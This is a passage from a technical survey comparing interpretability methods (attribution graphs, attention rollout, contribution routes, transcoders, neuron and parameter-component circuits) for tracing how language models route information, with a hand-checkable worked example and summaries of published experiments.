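Attribution graphs don't show why a model attends to a particular word, and Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this makes the graph "essentially useless". They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attends to the earlier "Sally" because that word follows another "Aunt".

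The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended has a more serious gap. The model correctly chose (B), 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Interventions then showed that three features for correct answers play a crucial role. The missing information would matter to anyone who wanted to know whether the model recalled the date or guessed.

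One could extend the graph to attention scores by crediting pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. The website Neuronpedia already offers graphs with separate attention nodes for Qwen3-1.7B.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total of all edges into the same target. The incoming edges of each node then sum to 1. If *N* is the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source, the influence of every node on every other is

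$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I .$$

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths of two edges, and so on. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output logit's row. If the graph has several logits, its influence is the average of its entries in their rows, weighted by the logits' probabilities. The algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total. It then does the same for the edges, with a threshold of 98%.

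These defaults typically leave a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary, but they have become a convention, and the open-source tool *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two. By default, the tool traces back from up to ten likely output tokens at once, so a user comparing its graph with another method's result has to select the same single token for both.

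The threshold greatly affects how complicated a computation looks. The next table shows this for a prompt about an invented organisation's acronym. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from nodes in the graph, rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes. Nodes with more influence count for more.

| Pruning threshold for nodes | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
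| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Under this rule, a node's rank depends on its entire paths to the output, so the rule can drop a long chain of moderately strong edges that the per-edge threshold in Information Flow Routes would keep.

### From a graph of features to scores for tokens

Comparing attribution graphs with rollout requires one score per input token. The influence matrix already contains these scores in its entries for the token embeddings. Like a rollout score, each is the sum of the strengths of all paths from a token to the output.

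Unlike rollout scores, the token scores in an attribution graph don't add up to 1, because some of the influence traced back from the output ends at error nodes instead of tokens. The tokens' total is the replacement score. If it is 0.61, error nodes account for the remaining 0.39. One could rescale the token scores to add up to 1, but this assumes that the unexplained part divides among the tokens in the same proportions as the rest. One could also assign each error node's share to the token at its position, but the state there may already contain information from other tokens.

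Using absolute values also means that an effect that lowers the logit is counted as if it raised it. Ge and colleagues offer a signed alternative. They prove that, in a linear graph like this one, the output node's value equals the sum of the signed attributions of all nodes without incoming edges, which are the embeddings and the error terms. Each node's attribution is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the output. The resulting token scores are in logit units, like those from ALTI-Logit.

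Signed and unsigned scores can rank tokens differently. Suppose a logit receives +6 from one feature, −4 from another and +2 directly from token Y, and that both features get all their input from token X. The unsigned scores are 10/12 for X and 2/12 for Y, while the signed scores are 2 for both. Reports that X ranks first in "the attribution graph" should therefore specify which score was used. Unsigned scores are more comparable to rollout scores, which are never negative.

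### How well the graphs match the model

Using features alone, without error terms, the replacement model with the largest cross-layer transcoder predicted the same next token as the 18-layer model for 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts where the 18-layer model was right but less than 80% confident, which excluded easy tokens.

The replacement and completeness scores measure how much of a graph runs through error nodes. A path that begins at an error node and then passes through several features counts as unexplained in the replacement score, but most of its steps count as explained in the completeness score. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone", the scores were as follows:

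| Transcoder, with 10 million features | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |

With per-layer transcoders, almost two thirds of the influence on this prediction starts at error nodes, although most individual steps are well explained. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report higher scores in *CLT-Forge* for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness. The models and prompts differ, so the gap doesn't show that their transcoders are better.

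An attribution graph can also fail completely on a single prompt, and an average over many prompts won't reveal this. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

Interventions test whether the paths are real. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. This change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. They point out that such experiments confirm the direct edges almost automatically, because the edges and the intervention use the same linear weights. The experiments therefore mainly test whether the predicted indirect effects occur.

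In one case study, Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph has one set of paths for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, which supports the idea of separate paths. The new last digit, 8, is the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

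These experiments test the direction of an effect better than its size. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activation to change the output, and they usually picked the layers where the intervention had the most effect. They also kept the attention weights fixed during the interventions, so a token that matters because it redirects attention would look unimportant in both the graph and the experiment.

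A broader test applied the same disturbance to the corrected substitute and the real model. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over the following layers, and larger transcoders did not help. A graph is therefore better evidence about a step of one or two layers than about a whole path from an early token to the output.

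### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

The same prompt can give different graphs depending on the transcoder. For a prompt containing an analogy about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 edges with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Models often amplify the same information across several layers, and per-layer transcoders need a new feature in each one. A single cross-layer feature can replace the whole chain, which makes the graph easier to read but may skip steps that the model takes.

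The graph also depends on how many features the transcoder has. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku continues with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became more specific as the transcoder grew. The researchers group similar features by hand to make the graph readable, so the simplified diagrams in their case studies also depend on their judgement.

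### Neurons as nodes

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether learned features are necessary. They argue that earlier comparisons wrongly treated the entries of an MLP's output vector as its neurons, when the MLP produces that vector by mixing its neurons' activations. Circuits made from the activations themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the output entries.

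One test gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", where the model has to choose between "like" and "likes". The model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb form when all but about 200 MLP neurons were set to their average values, and lost nearly all of it when only those 200 were. Circuits of SAE features needed about as many nodes for the same result. When individual edges were removed, a circuit that kept over 80% of the preference still had about 100,000 edges.

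Neurons are part of the model, so the graph needs no error nodes for the MLPs, but the method has to linearise more. It freezes attention and normalisation, as Ameisen and colleagues do, and also part of the neurons' activation function. In Llama, a neuron's activation is a product of two numbers that both depend on the MLP's input. Multiplying inputs by gradients would count this product twice, so the method halves the gradient. This gives the correct total, but splitting the credit equally between the two numbers is a convention.

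Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example on Llama 3.1 8B. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same kinds of group as in the transcoder graph, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states, but changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer. The neurons also fit their labels less neatly than features do. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

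Two methods found the same intermediate step in different models, which is good evidence for the step. It is less clear which kind of node is better. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did better than neurons, but they had set every neuron below a certain activation to zero, which Arora and colleagues say made the test unfair to neurons. But Arora and colleagues' own agreement test compared neurons with SAEs, not with cross-layer transcoders.

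### Parameter components as nodes

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide a model's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of matrices that each read one direction and write one direction. A four-layer model with 67 million parameters used about 10,000 of these components overall, and an average of 205 at each token position.

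The training looks for components that are mostly unnecessary on any given input. It should be possible to remove the unnecessary ones in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output, even if an adversarial search picks the worst combination. A second network estimates the causal importance $g$ of each component, between 0 and 1. The edge from component $c'$ to component $c$ is

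$$\text{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\; g_{c'} ,$$

where $a$ is how strongly a component acts on this input and the star means that the gradient skips paths through other components. The formula resembles the one for features, except that it also weights the source by its importance.

Because the query and key matrices also have components, this graph can include what sets the attention weights. On the prompt "< u , v", which the model continues with ">", information about the open bracket reaches "v" in layer 1. This information then helps activate a query component in layer 2 that directs attention to opening brackets. A graph with frozen attention would have no edge for this effect.

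Bushnaq and colleagues also show how much a graph depends on the pruning test. Their model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" with a probability of 0.586. They searched for components that suffice on their own and found six. One path carries the information that a princess is female through the attention in layer 3, and another leads from the verb "lost" to pronouns. With only these six components, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. But it fell below 0.0005 when an adversarial search chose how much of the other components to put back.

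A search that accounted for such combinations kept 150 components, and the probability under the same kind of attack was 0.443. Both graphs had the same two main paths. The six components promote "her", but they don't suppress the computations that would lead to other words. The small graph therefore shows the two main paths correctly but omits other parts of the model that matter to the prediction.

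### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish an attribution graph from a computational graph. A computational graph specifies how to compute each node from the nodes before it, which is enough to calculate the output for a new input. An attribution graph gives one number per edge, measuring how strongly one node influenced another on this input, so nobody could calculate the output from it without the original model. The same is true of rollout and contribution routes, whose edges are also numbers from a single run.

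An edge computed from a gradient can differ from the effect of removing its source when the function is far from linear. If a head gives almost all its attention to one token, a small change in its query or key barely moves the attention weights, so the gradient and the edge are both close to zero. Removing the source could still shift the head's attention to other tokens and change the prediction.

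## A small worked example in which the three graphs disagree

The example below reduces a transformer to a single attention step that a reader can check by hand. We chose the numbers to make the three graphs disagree as clearly as possible. Because we know exactly how this model reaches its answer, which we know only partly for GPT-2 small, we can compare each graph with the actual mechanism.

### The model

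The prompt has three tokens, A, B and C, followed by a final position where the model makes its prediction. The model has one attention head, and for simplicity the final position doesn't attend to itself. The exponentials of the head's scores for A, B and C are 12, 5 and 3, which add up to 20, so the softmax gives attention weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15.

The residual stream has only two coordinates. The final position starts at (1, 0), and the head adds each token's value vector multiplied by its attention weight:

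| Source | Attention weight | Value vector | Vector in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | 0.25 | (8, 0) | (2, 0) |
| C | 0.15 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.6) |
| Final position's own residual stream | – | – | (1, 0) |

The sum is (3, 0.6), and only C adds to the second coordinate. A single feature then reads that coordinate and sets the target token's logit to its value, 0.6.

### Scoring the tokens

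Rollout halves the attention weights and gives the other half to the residual stream. A gets 0.30, B 0.125, C 0.075 and the final position 0.50, so A ranks first among the earlier tokens although the head copies nothing from it. With one layer, each token has only one edge to the final position, so attention flow and the strongest-path score that Jin and colleagues use would rank the tokens in the same order. No way of combining paths can correct this ranking, because the attention weights already put A first.

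The proximity rule from Information Flow Routes compares each vector with the sum. The norm of the sum is 3 + 0.6 = 3.6, and the rule subtracts each vector's distance from it:

| Source | Distance from (3, 0.6) | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.556 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.167 |
| Final position | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.278 |

B comes first because it supplies most of the final state. But it supplies only the first coordinate, which the feature doesn't read.

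In the attribution graph, the weight of the edge from a token to the feature is the dot product of the vector the token contributes to the sum and the feature's encoder vector, (0, 1). This gives 0.6 for C and zero for A, B and the final position's own residual stream. The feature passes the 0.6 on to the logit, so the pruned graph has a single path from C through the feature to the answer.

Contribution routes and the attribution graph differ partly because they explain different things. Suppose the target were another token, whose logit equals the first coordinate. The attribution graph would then give 2 to B, 1 to the final position and nothing to C, while the other two graphs would stay the same. In the original example, ALTI-Logit, which scores contributions to one chosen logit, would give all 0.6 to C, as the attribution graph does. The choice of target therefore separates contribution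 routes from the attribution graph here, and the use of features makes no difference.

A real attribution graph has many features between two tokens. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds up the attributions between all the features at each pair of tokens to get token-to-token edges like the ones in this example.

Ignoring the target can also remove the decisive token from a graph. At the threshold of 0.04 that Ferrando and Voita used for the Mary-and-John graph, C stays in the graph with an importance of 0.167. If B's value vector were (54, 0) instead of (8, 0), C's importance would be 0.6/15.1, or just under 0.04, and C would drop out of it. The logit would still be 0.6, all of it from C.

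### Deleting a value vector or masking a token

We can test how much a token matters here in two simple ways. The first is to set its value vector to zero while keeping every attention weight fixed. Doing this to A changes nothing, since its value vector was already zero. Doing it to B changes the final state to (1, 0.6) but leaves the logit at 0.6. Doing it to C lowers the logit to 0.

The second is to mask the token, which removes it from the softmax, so the remaining weights grow to sum to 1. Without A, the exponentials 5 and 3 remain, so B's weight becomes 5/8 and C's becomes 3/8. The head now copies 0.375 × (0, 4) = (0, 1.5) from C, and the logit rises to 1.5. Without B, C's weight is 3/15 and the logit is 0.8. Without C, nothing contributes to the second coordinate and the logit is 0.

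| Token | Logit after deleting its value vector | Change | Logit after masking it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1.5 | +0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| C | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The head copies nothing from A, yet masking A has the largest effect. A takes up 60% of the attention, which limits how much the head copies from C.

We can write both effects as formulas. Let $a_k$ be the attention weight of token *k*, $u_k$ the second coordinate of its value vector, and $z = \sum_j a_j u_j = 0.6$ the original logit. The changes are

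$$\text{deleting: } -a_k u_k, \qquad \text{masking: } \frac{a_k}{1-a_k}\,(z - u_k).$$

Deleting a token's value vector removes what the token supplies, but masking it changes the head's output only if the token's value differs from the head's weighted average. Masking can therefore also miss a token that contributes a lot. If all three tokens had the value vector (0, 4), the logit would be 4. Deleting A's vector would lower it by 2.4, but masking A would leave it at 4, because B and C would supply the same content in its place.

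### What each graph gets right

Rollout correctly shows that A receives most of the attention, which is why masking A has such a large effect. But it presents A as the main source of information, when A actually keeps the logit down. Contribution routes correctly show that A passes on nothing and that B accounts for most of the final state. They don't show that B is irrelevant to this prediction. Only the attribution graph identifies C as the source of the logit, but someone who relied on it alone would expect no change from masking A.

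If we had to pick the best graph by experiment, the answer would depend on the experiment. The next table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each graph's scores for A, B and C and three measures of their effect:

| Measure of a token's effect | Attention rollout | Contribution routes | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the change after deletion | −0.87 | 0 | 1 |
| Size of the change after masking | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
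| Fall in the logit after masking | −1 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

The last two rows use the same experiment, but the second of them ignores whether the logit rose or fell. That difference alone moves rollout from best to worst. Researchers face the same choice with real models. When Jin and colleagues replaced words in a prompt, they used the absolute size of the change as their main measure and the signed change as a secondary one.

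Deletion uses the same frozen attention weights as the attribution graph's edges, so the graph's perfect score in the first row is not independent evidence for the graph.

### Edges for the attention scores

One could try to repair the attribution graph by adding edges for the attention scores. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, trace a prediction back through queries and keys as well as value vectors. To measure how sensitive the target is to a token's attention score, they multiply the token's attention weight by the difference between its value and the head's average value, in the direction of the target. In the example, this is

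$$a_k\,(u_k - z),$$

or −0.36 for A, −0.15 for B and +0.51 for C. A now has a negative score, which correctly indicates that more attention to A would lower the logit.

The sizes are still misleading, because C has a larger sensitivity than A, but masking A has the larger effect. The formula describes a small change in an attention score, and masking is a very large one. For this head, dividing the sensitivity by $1 - a_k$ and reversing its sign gives the exact effect of masking. For A, this is 0.36/0.40 = 0.9. The sensitivity therefore understates the effect most for the tokens that receive the most attention.

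Following keys and queries doesn't always help. UNPACK, Chen and colleagues' method, also follows them, but it first divides a head's credit among the source tokens according to what each one supplied to the output. A supplied nothing, so it gets no credit, and UNPACK has nothing to pass back through A's key.

### Both edits in a trained model

*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares deletion and masking in $\pi_{0.5}$, a robot-control model that plans 50 actions at a time from camera images and a written instruction. The edited token is the marker at the start of the input, which receives a lot of attention and has a short value vector, as attention sinks do.

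Zheng and colleagues measured how far each edit moved the planned actions from the original plan in 15 starting situations. The median difference was 0.238 when they deleted the marker's value vector and 0.036 when they masked the marker. Replacing the value vector with the one from another observation made a difference of only 0.003. The plan depends on the vector being there, but hardly on which observation it comes from. They compare the vector to a bias, a constant that the model adds regardless of the input.

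When Zheng and colleagues measured the immediate change in the attention block's output, masking had a larger effect than deletion, with an average size of 5.67 against 2.96. (They left out positions where the marker received almost all of a head's attention.) This counts against the explanation that masking had the smaller final effect because the other tokens, with their increased weights, made up for the missing vector. The order reverses somewhere in the later layers and the repeated steps by which the model refines its plan, but they did not find out how. The worked example has no later layers, so it can't reproduce this reversal.

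In simulated tasks, the robot succeeded in 107 of 250 attempts with the unedited model, 140 with the value vector deleted and 116 with the marker masked. The increase from masking is small enough to be chance. All of these results come from one trained version of one model, but they show that a token with a short value vector can still be important, and that deletion and masking can lead to very different conclusions about the same token's importance.

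### Published comparisons

A literature search up to December 2026 found no study that runs all three kinds of graph on one prompt. The comparisons it found are pairwise.

Jantsch and colleagues compared rollout with Information Flow Routes on Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the embeddings of the highest-ranked tokens with zeros, which should lower the probability of the correct next token. Then they did the same to all the other tokens, which should leave the probability high. The overall score is the difference between the two results, so higher is better:

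| Ranking method | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |
| Mean attention from the last token | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |

Rollout did better than contribution routes on all three datasets, but averaging the last token's attention weights did better than both. On factual statements, rollout and contribution routes did worse than a random order.

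In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a small advantage in the other direction. They ran both methods on the same responses of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. On one benchmark, MMStar, they removed image and text tokens in order of importance and averaged the likelihood of the original response over the steps. The average was 0.222 for Information Flow Routes and 0.273 for rollout, where lower is better. When they restored the tokens in the same order, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.507 and 0.501. These scores evaluate explanations of a whole response, including its written reasoning, whereas the Llama test concerns a single token.

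Contribution routes also did well in a test on GPT-2 small by Chen and colleagues that did not include rollout. They set token embeddings to zero one after another, in order of importance and in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two probability curves. Information Flow Routes scored 0.084 over 300 sentences, close to UNPACK's 0.085 and far above a random order (−0.001). So the same method can be nearly the best in one model and worse than chance in another, even though both tests set embeddings to zero. A token with a zero embedding supplies different content but still takes part in the softmax, so this kind of test isn't equivalent to deletion or masking.

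*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) comes closest to combining attention with an attribution graph. In its graph for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" connect directly to the answer "small". Next to the graph, it shows the attention patterns that account for 80% of the attribution. In a model with additional training to make attention sparse, the heads involved read from "large" and write to the final position. These patterns explain how the information reaches that position, but they are selected by how much each attention link contributes to the edge. In the worked example, the same procedure would show the head's attention to C and leave out its attention to A.

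## The view that disagreement exposes faulty graphs

On this view, a conflict between two flow graphs usually means at least one is wrong about the model. Every method makes assumptions about how the model moves information, and researchers can test many of them without first deciding which graph to believe. If an assumption is false and the graph's ranking depends on it, the graph has a fault with a known cause. Attention rollout and attribution graphs both have faults of this kind.

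### Attention sinks

Rollout assumes that an attention weight is the share of information that a position passes on. Attention sinks, which receive much attention but pass on little, are the clearest exception. The softmax encourages sinks because it makes a head's weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend somewhere. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, point out that softmax can never give a visible position a weight of exactly zero. In earlier experiments that they cite, sinks became weaker when ReLU, which can output zero, replaced the softmax.

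A rollout graph may rank a prompt's first token highest while contribution routes assign it almost no weight. The value vectors, which rollout ignores, can show which graph is right about the content copied from that token, but not whether the model's output depends on it. In Zheng and colleagues' robot-control model, the start marker had a short value vector, but deleting it changed the robot's plan considerably.

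Attribution graphs have a different weakness at the same token. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on the language model Qwen3-8B. They discarded every token whose MLP input or output had a norm more than 20 times the average at any layer, because such outliers would destabilise training. Nearly all the discarded tokens were the first in their sequence. They also excluded these tokens from testing, so the published error rates don't cover the first position, where attention sinks usually occur.

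### The pull towards early tokens

In GPT-style models, a causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones, so the first token can attend only to itself. In a rollout, any weight that reaches the first token stays there, and every other position passes a little more weight to it in each layer.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, and token 2 attends equally to itself and to token 1 in every layer. Rollout gives half of each edge weight to the residual stream, so token 2 keeps 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its own weight per layer. After 12 layers it has $0.75^{12}$, or about 3%, and token 1 has the other 97%. The attention weights don't favour token 1, so the whole difference comes from the mask and the repeated multiplication.

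Wu and colleagues prove a general version for models without a residual stream. If the query and key matrices stay within fixed bounds, and the value matrices do so too when multiplied across layers, the share of token *j* after *t* layers is at most

$$C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^{t},$$

where *C* and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The share of every token except the first shrinks towards zero, and it does so whatever the text means. Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens slows the shift but doesn't stop it. If the first *K* tokens form a prefix that every token can see, the weight gathers on all *K* of them. Wu and colleagues connect this to attention sinks, which also tend to appear at positions that every other token can reach.

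The residual stream can change the outcome. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that any constant attention share moves all the weight to the first token, which is a special case of a more general result. If the sum of the attention shares over all layers grows without limit, the first token ends up with all the weight, but if the sum stays finite, later tokens keep some. Real models have finitely many layers, but the size of the shares matters at ordinary depths too. In the two-token example, an attention share of 0.2 instead of 0.5 would leave token 2 with $0.9^{12}$, or 28%, of the weight.

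However, a high score for an early token can be correct, because a model may really depend more on its first tokens. Herasimchyk and colleagues describe how the causal mask favours early tokens, while a strong residual stream and position encodings that favour nearby tokens increase the weight of recent ones. In the models they studied, these effects together give the beginning and end of a text more influence than the middle, and the influence they measured with gradients follows a similar pattern. Rollout exaggerates the influence of early tokens, and on a single prompt it is hard to tell how much of an early token's score comes from its position. If the ranking hardly changes when the words change, as Jin and colleagues found for attention flow, that is a strong sign that position accounts for most of the score.

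### Rollout against ALTI on BERT-type models

If rollout's edge weights are at fault, better ones should improve the ranking even when the rest of the method stays the same. Ferrando and colleagues provided a test in 2022 when they compared rollout and ALTI with a third method, GlobEnc, which multiplies matrices across layers in the same way but fills them with the lengths of the copied vectors.

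The researchers deleted the top-ranked words and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, which should be a lot if the ranking is good. They call this score comprehensiveness. For the second score, sufficiency, they kept only the top-ranked words, and the probability should then fall very little. Both scores average over several cut-offs, up to half of the words. The results for BERT were as follows:

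| Task | Score | Rollout | GlobEnc | ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short movie reviews (SST-2) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.074 | 0.174 | 0.317 |
| | Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.270 | 0.125 | 0.044 |
| Long movie reviews (IMDB) | Comprehensiveness | 0.090 | 0.207 | 0.308 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.185 | 0.117 | 0.031 |
| Singular or plural verb | Comprehensiveness | 0.108 | 0.251 | 0.372 |
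| | Sufficiency | 0.292 | 0.178 | 0.088 |

Accounting for the copied vectors roughly doubles rollout's comprehensiveness, and accounting for their direction raises it again. ALTI also scored higher than rollout on the short reviews in two related models, 0.269 to 0.076 in RoBERTa and 0.332 to 0.152 in DistilBERT. This supports the diagnosis that the problem is the attention weights rather than the multiplication.

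The result comes from older models that have no causal mask and here only had to choose between two classes, so it doesn't show that contribution routes beat rollout in general. On Llama 3.1 8B, Jantsch and colleagues found that rollout did better than Information Flow Routes, even though the latter uses the same closeness rule as ALTI. ALTI also shares one of rollout's faults, which is that its scores don't depend on the output.

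### Rollout on models that generate text

An example from Abnar and Zuidema shows why the missing output matters. Their small model correctly predicted a singular rather than plural verb after a phrase like "the article on large systems". Rollout and attention flow gave high weights both to "article", which determines the right answer, and to "systems", which favours the wrong one. Neither method can mark one word as supporting the answer and the other as opposing it.

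Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, tried to adapt rollout to models that generate text by adding the answer to the end of the prompt and counting only the attention from the answer's tokens. Their own method, AtMan, intervenes by weakening the attention scores of one input token at a time throughout the model, then measures how much less likely the answer becomes.

The first test used the language model GPT-J and questions about a paragraph in which people had marked the words that contain the answer. On average, 23% of rollout's total score fell on the marked words, against 74% for AtMan. Rollout still did much better than a method that gives every token the same score, which would have placed about 2% on the marked words, their share of an average paragraph.

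Rollout did worse on images. The researchers asked MAGMA, a model that reads images and text, what a picture showed, and compared each method's scores with the outline of the object. Rollout placed 44% of its score inside the outline and AtMan placed 66%. The objects covered 56% of the picture on average, so spreading the score evenly would have put more of it inside the outline than rollout did.

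Much of rollout's score went to the last two patches of the image, whatever the image showed. Deiseroth and colleagues suggest that the causal mask may be responsible, but this is a guess, and it fits poorly with the theory above, which predicts a shift towards the first tokens. Ignoring the last patch improved the scores but left rollout with no information about that part of the image. Both tests assume that the model uses the words or patches that a person would mark. The concentration of weight at a fixed position doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is better evidence of a fault.

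### Attention compared with intervention

Rollout also averages attention across the heads in each layer. If one head attends to token A and copies nothing, while another attends to token B and copies a long vector, the average gives both tokens the same weight. A recent experiment suggests that weighting heads by how strongly they attend does not fix this.

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studied Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between options, each with a short name and a description. Laya scores each option at a marker placed in front of it. The researchers moved each name to another option's description and left the descriptions alone. In a sample of 320 questions, a version of Laya that they had fine-tuned chose the option with the right name but the wrong description 67% of the time.

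Blocking attention from each marker to the name beside it, in layers 14 to 17 only, cut the error rate to 16%, while accuracy on the original questions stayed at 90%. Blocking attention from the markers to the question, the other options or the text had no effect. The model therefore moves information from the names to the markers in these middle layers.

Averaged over heads, attention from markers to names was highest in roughly the layers where blocking it mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Across individual heads the correlation was 0.01, so a head's attention to the names didn't help predict whether the head mattered. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because removing any single head had an effect of at most 9 percentage points, and rankings of small effects are noisy. The result also may not generalize, since Laya has no causal mask and the questions were synthetic. Even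 so, the experiment shows that attention weights can identify the layers that matter without identifying the heads, so a disagreement about heads is weaker evidence of a faulty graph when one of the methods relies on attention alone.

### A transcoder that skips a step

Rollout's faults come from what its formula omits. Attribution graphs can be wrong in a less visible way, because they describe a substitute for the model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting. Many algorithms sort a list correctly, and you can't tell from the sorted list which one was used. Similarly, a transcoder can match an MLP's output while computing it differently.

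In a typical language model nobody knows the true computation well enough to check this. Lange and colleagues therefore built a network by hand for *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026). It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

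$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If *a* and *b* differ, either *e* or *f* equals 1; otherwise both are 0. The same holds for *g* and *h* with the other pair. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the two results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

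| Inputs (a, b, c, d) | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A correct graph has to show two steps, from the inputs to the XOR results and from those results to the answer. Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer and a per-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced every output perfectly. The per-layer version kept the two steps. Its second-layer features took input only from *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* and were active only when the answer was true.

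The cross-layer version had no active features in the second layer and used eight features in the first layer as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the XOR results and the final answer. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and set the matching results to zero. The resulting graph has edges from the inputs to the XOR results and from the inputs to the answer, but none from the XOR results to the answer.

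An intervention shows that the cross-layer graph is wrong. For the inputs 1, −1, 1, −1, both *e* and *g* are 1, and so is the answer. Setting *e* to zero before the second layer reads it changes the answer to ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The graph predicts no change because it has no path from *e* to *i*.

One might ask whether this matters when the outputs are all correct. It matters as soon as someone uses the graph to predict what happens under new conditions. Consider a one-step shortcut that adds up four units of the form

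$$\text{ReLU}\bigl(\pm(a-b)\pm(c-d)-3\bigr),$$

one for each choice of signs. It agrees with the network on all 16 inputs. But for the inputs 2, −1, 1, 1, which never occur in training, the network gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0.

### Why the penalty rewards the shortcut

The cross-layer transcoder found the lookup table because of how its training measures simplicity. Ameisen and colleagues penalise the activity of the features with the term

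$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\bigl(c\,\lVert W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\, a^{\ell}_i\bigr),$$

where $a^{\ell}_i$ is the activation of feature *i* in layer $\ell$, and λ and *c* are constants. The vector $W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}$ contains all the decoder vectors of the feature, joined end to end. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of *N* layers therefore has a norm of $\sqrt{N}$ and not *N*. With two layers and activations of 1, a single feature that writes to both has a norm of 1.41, while two separate features have a combined norm of 2. The tanh function levels off for large values, which makes the extra writing cheaper still. In transcoders that limit the number of active features directly, it costs nothing.

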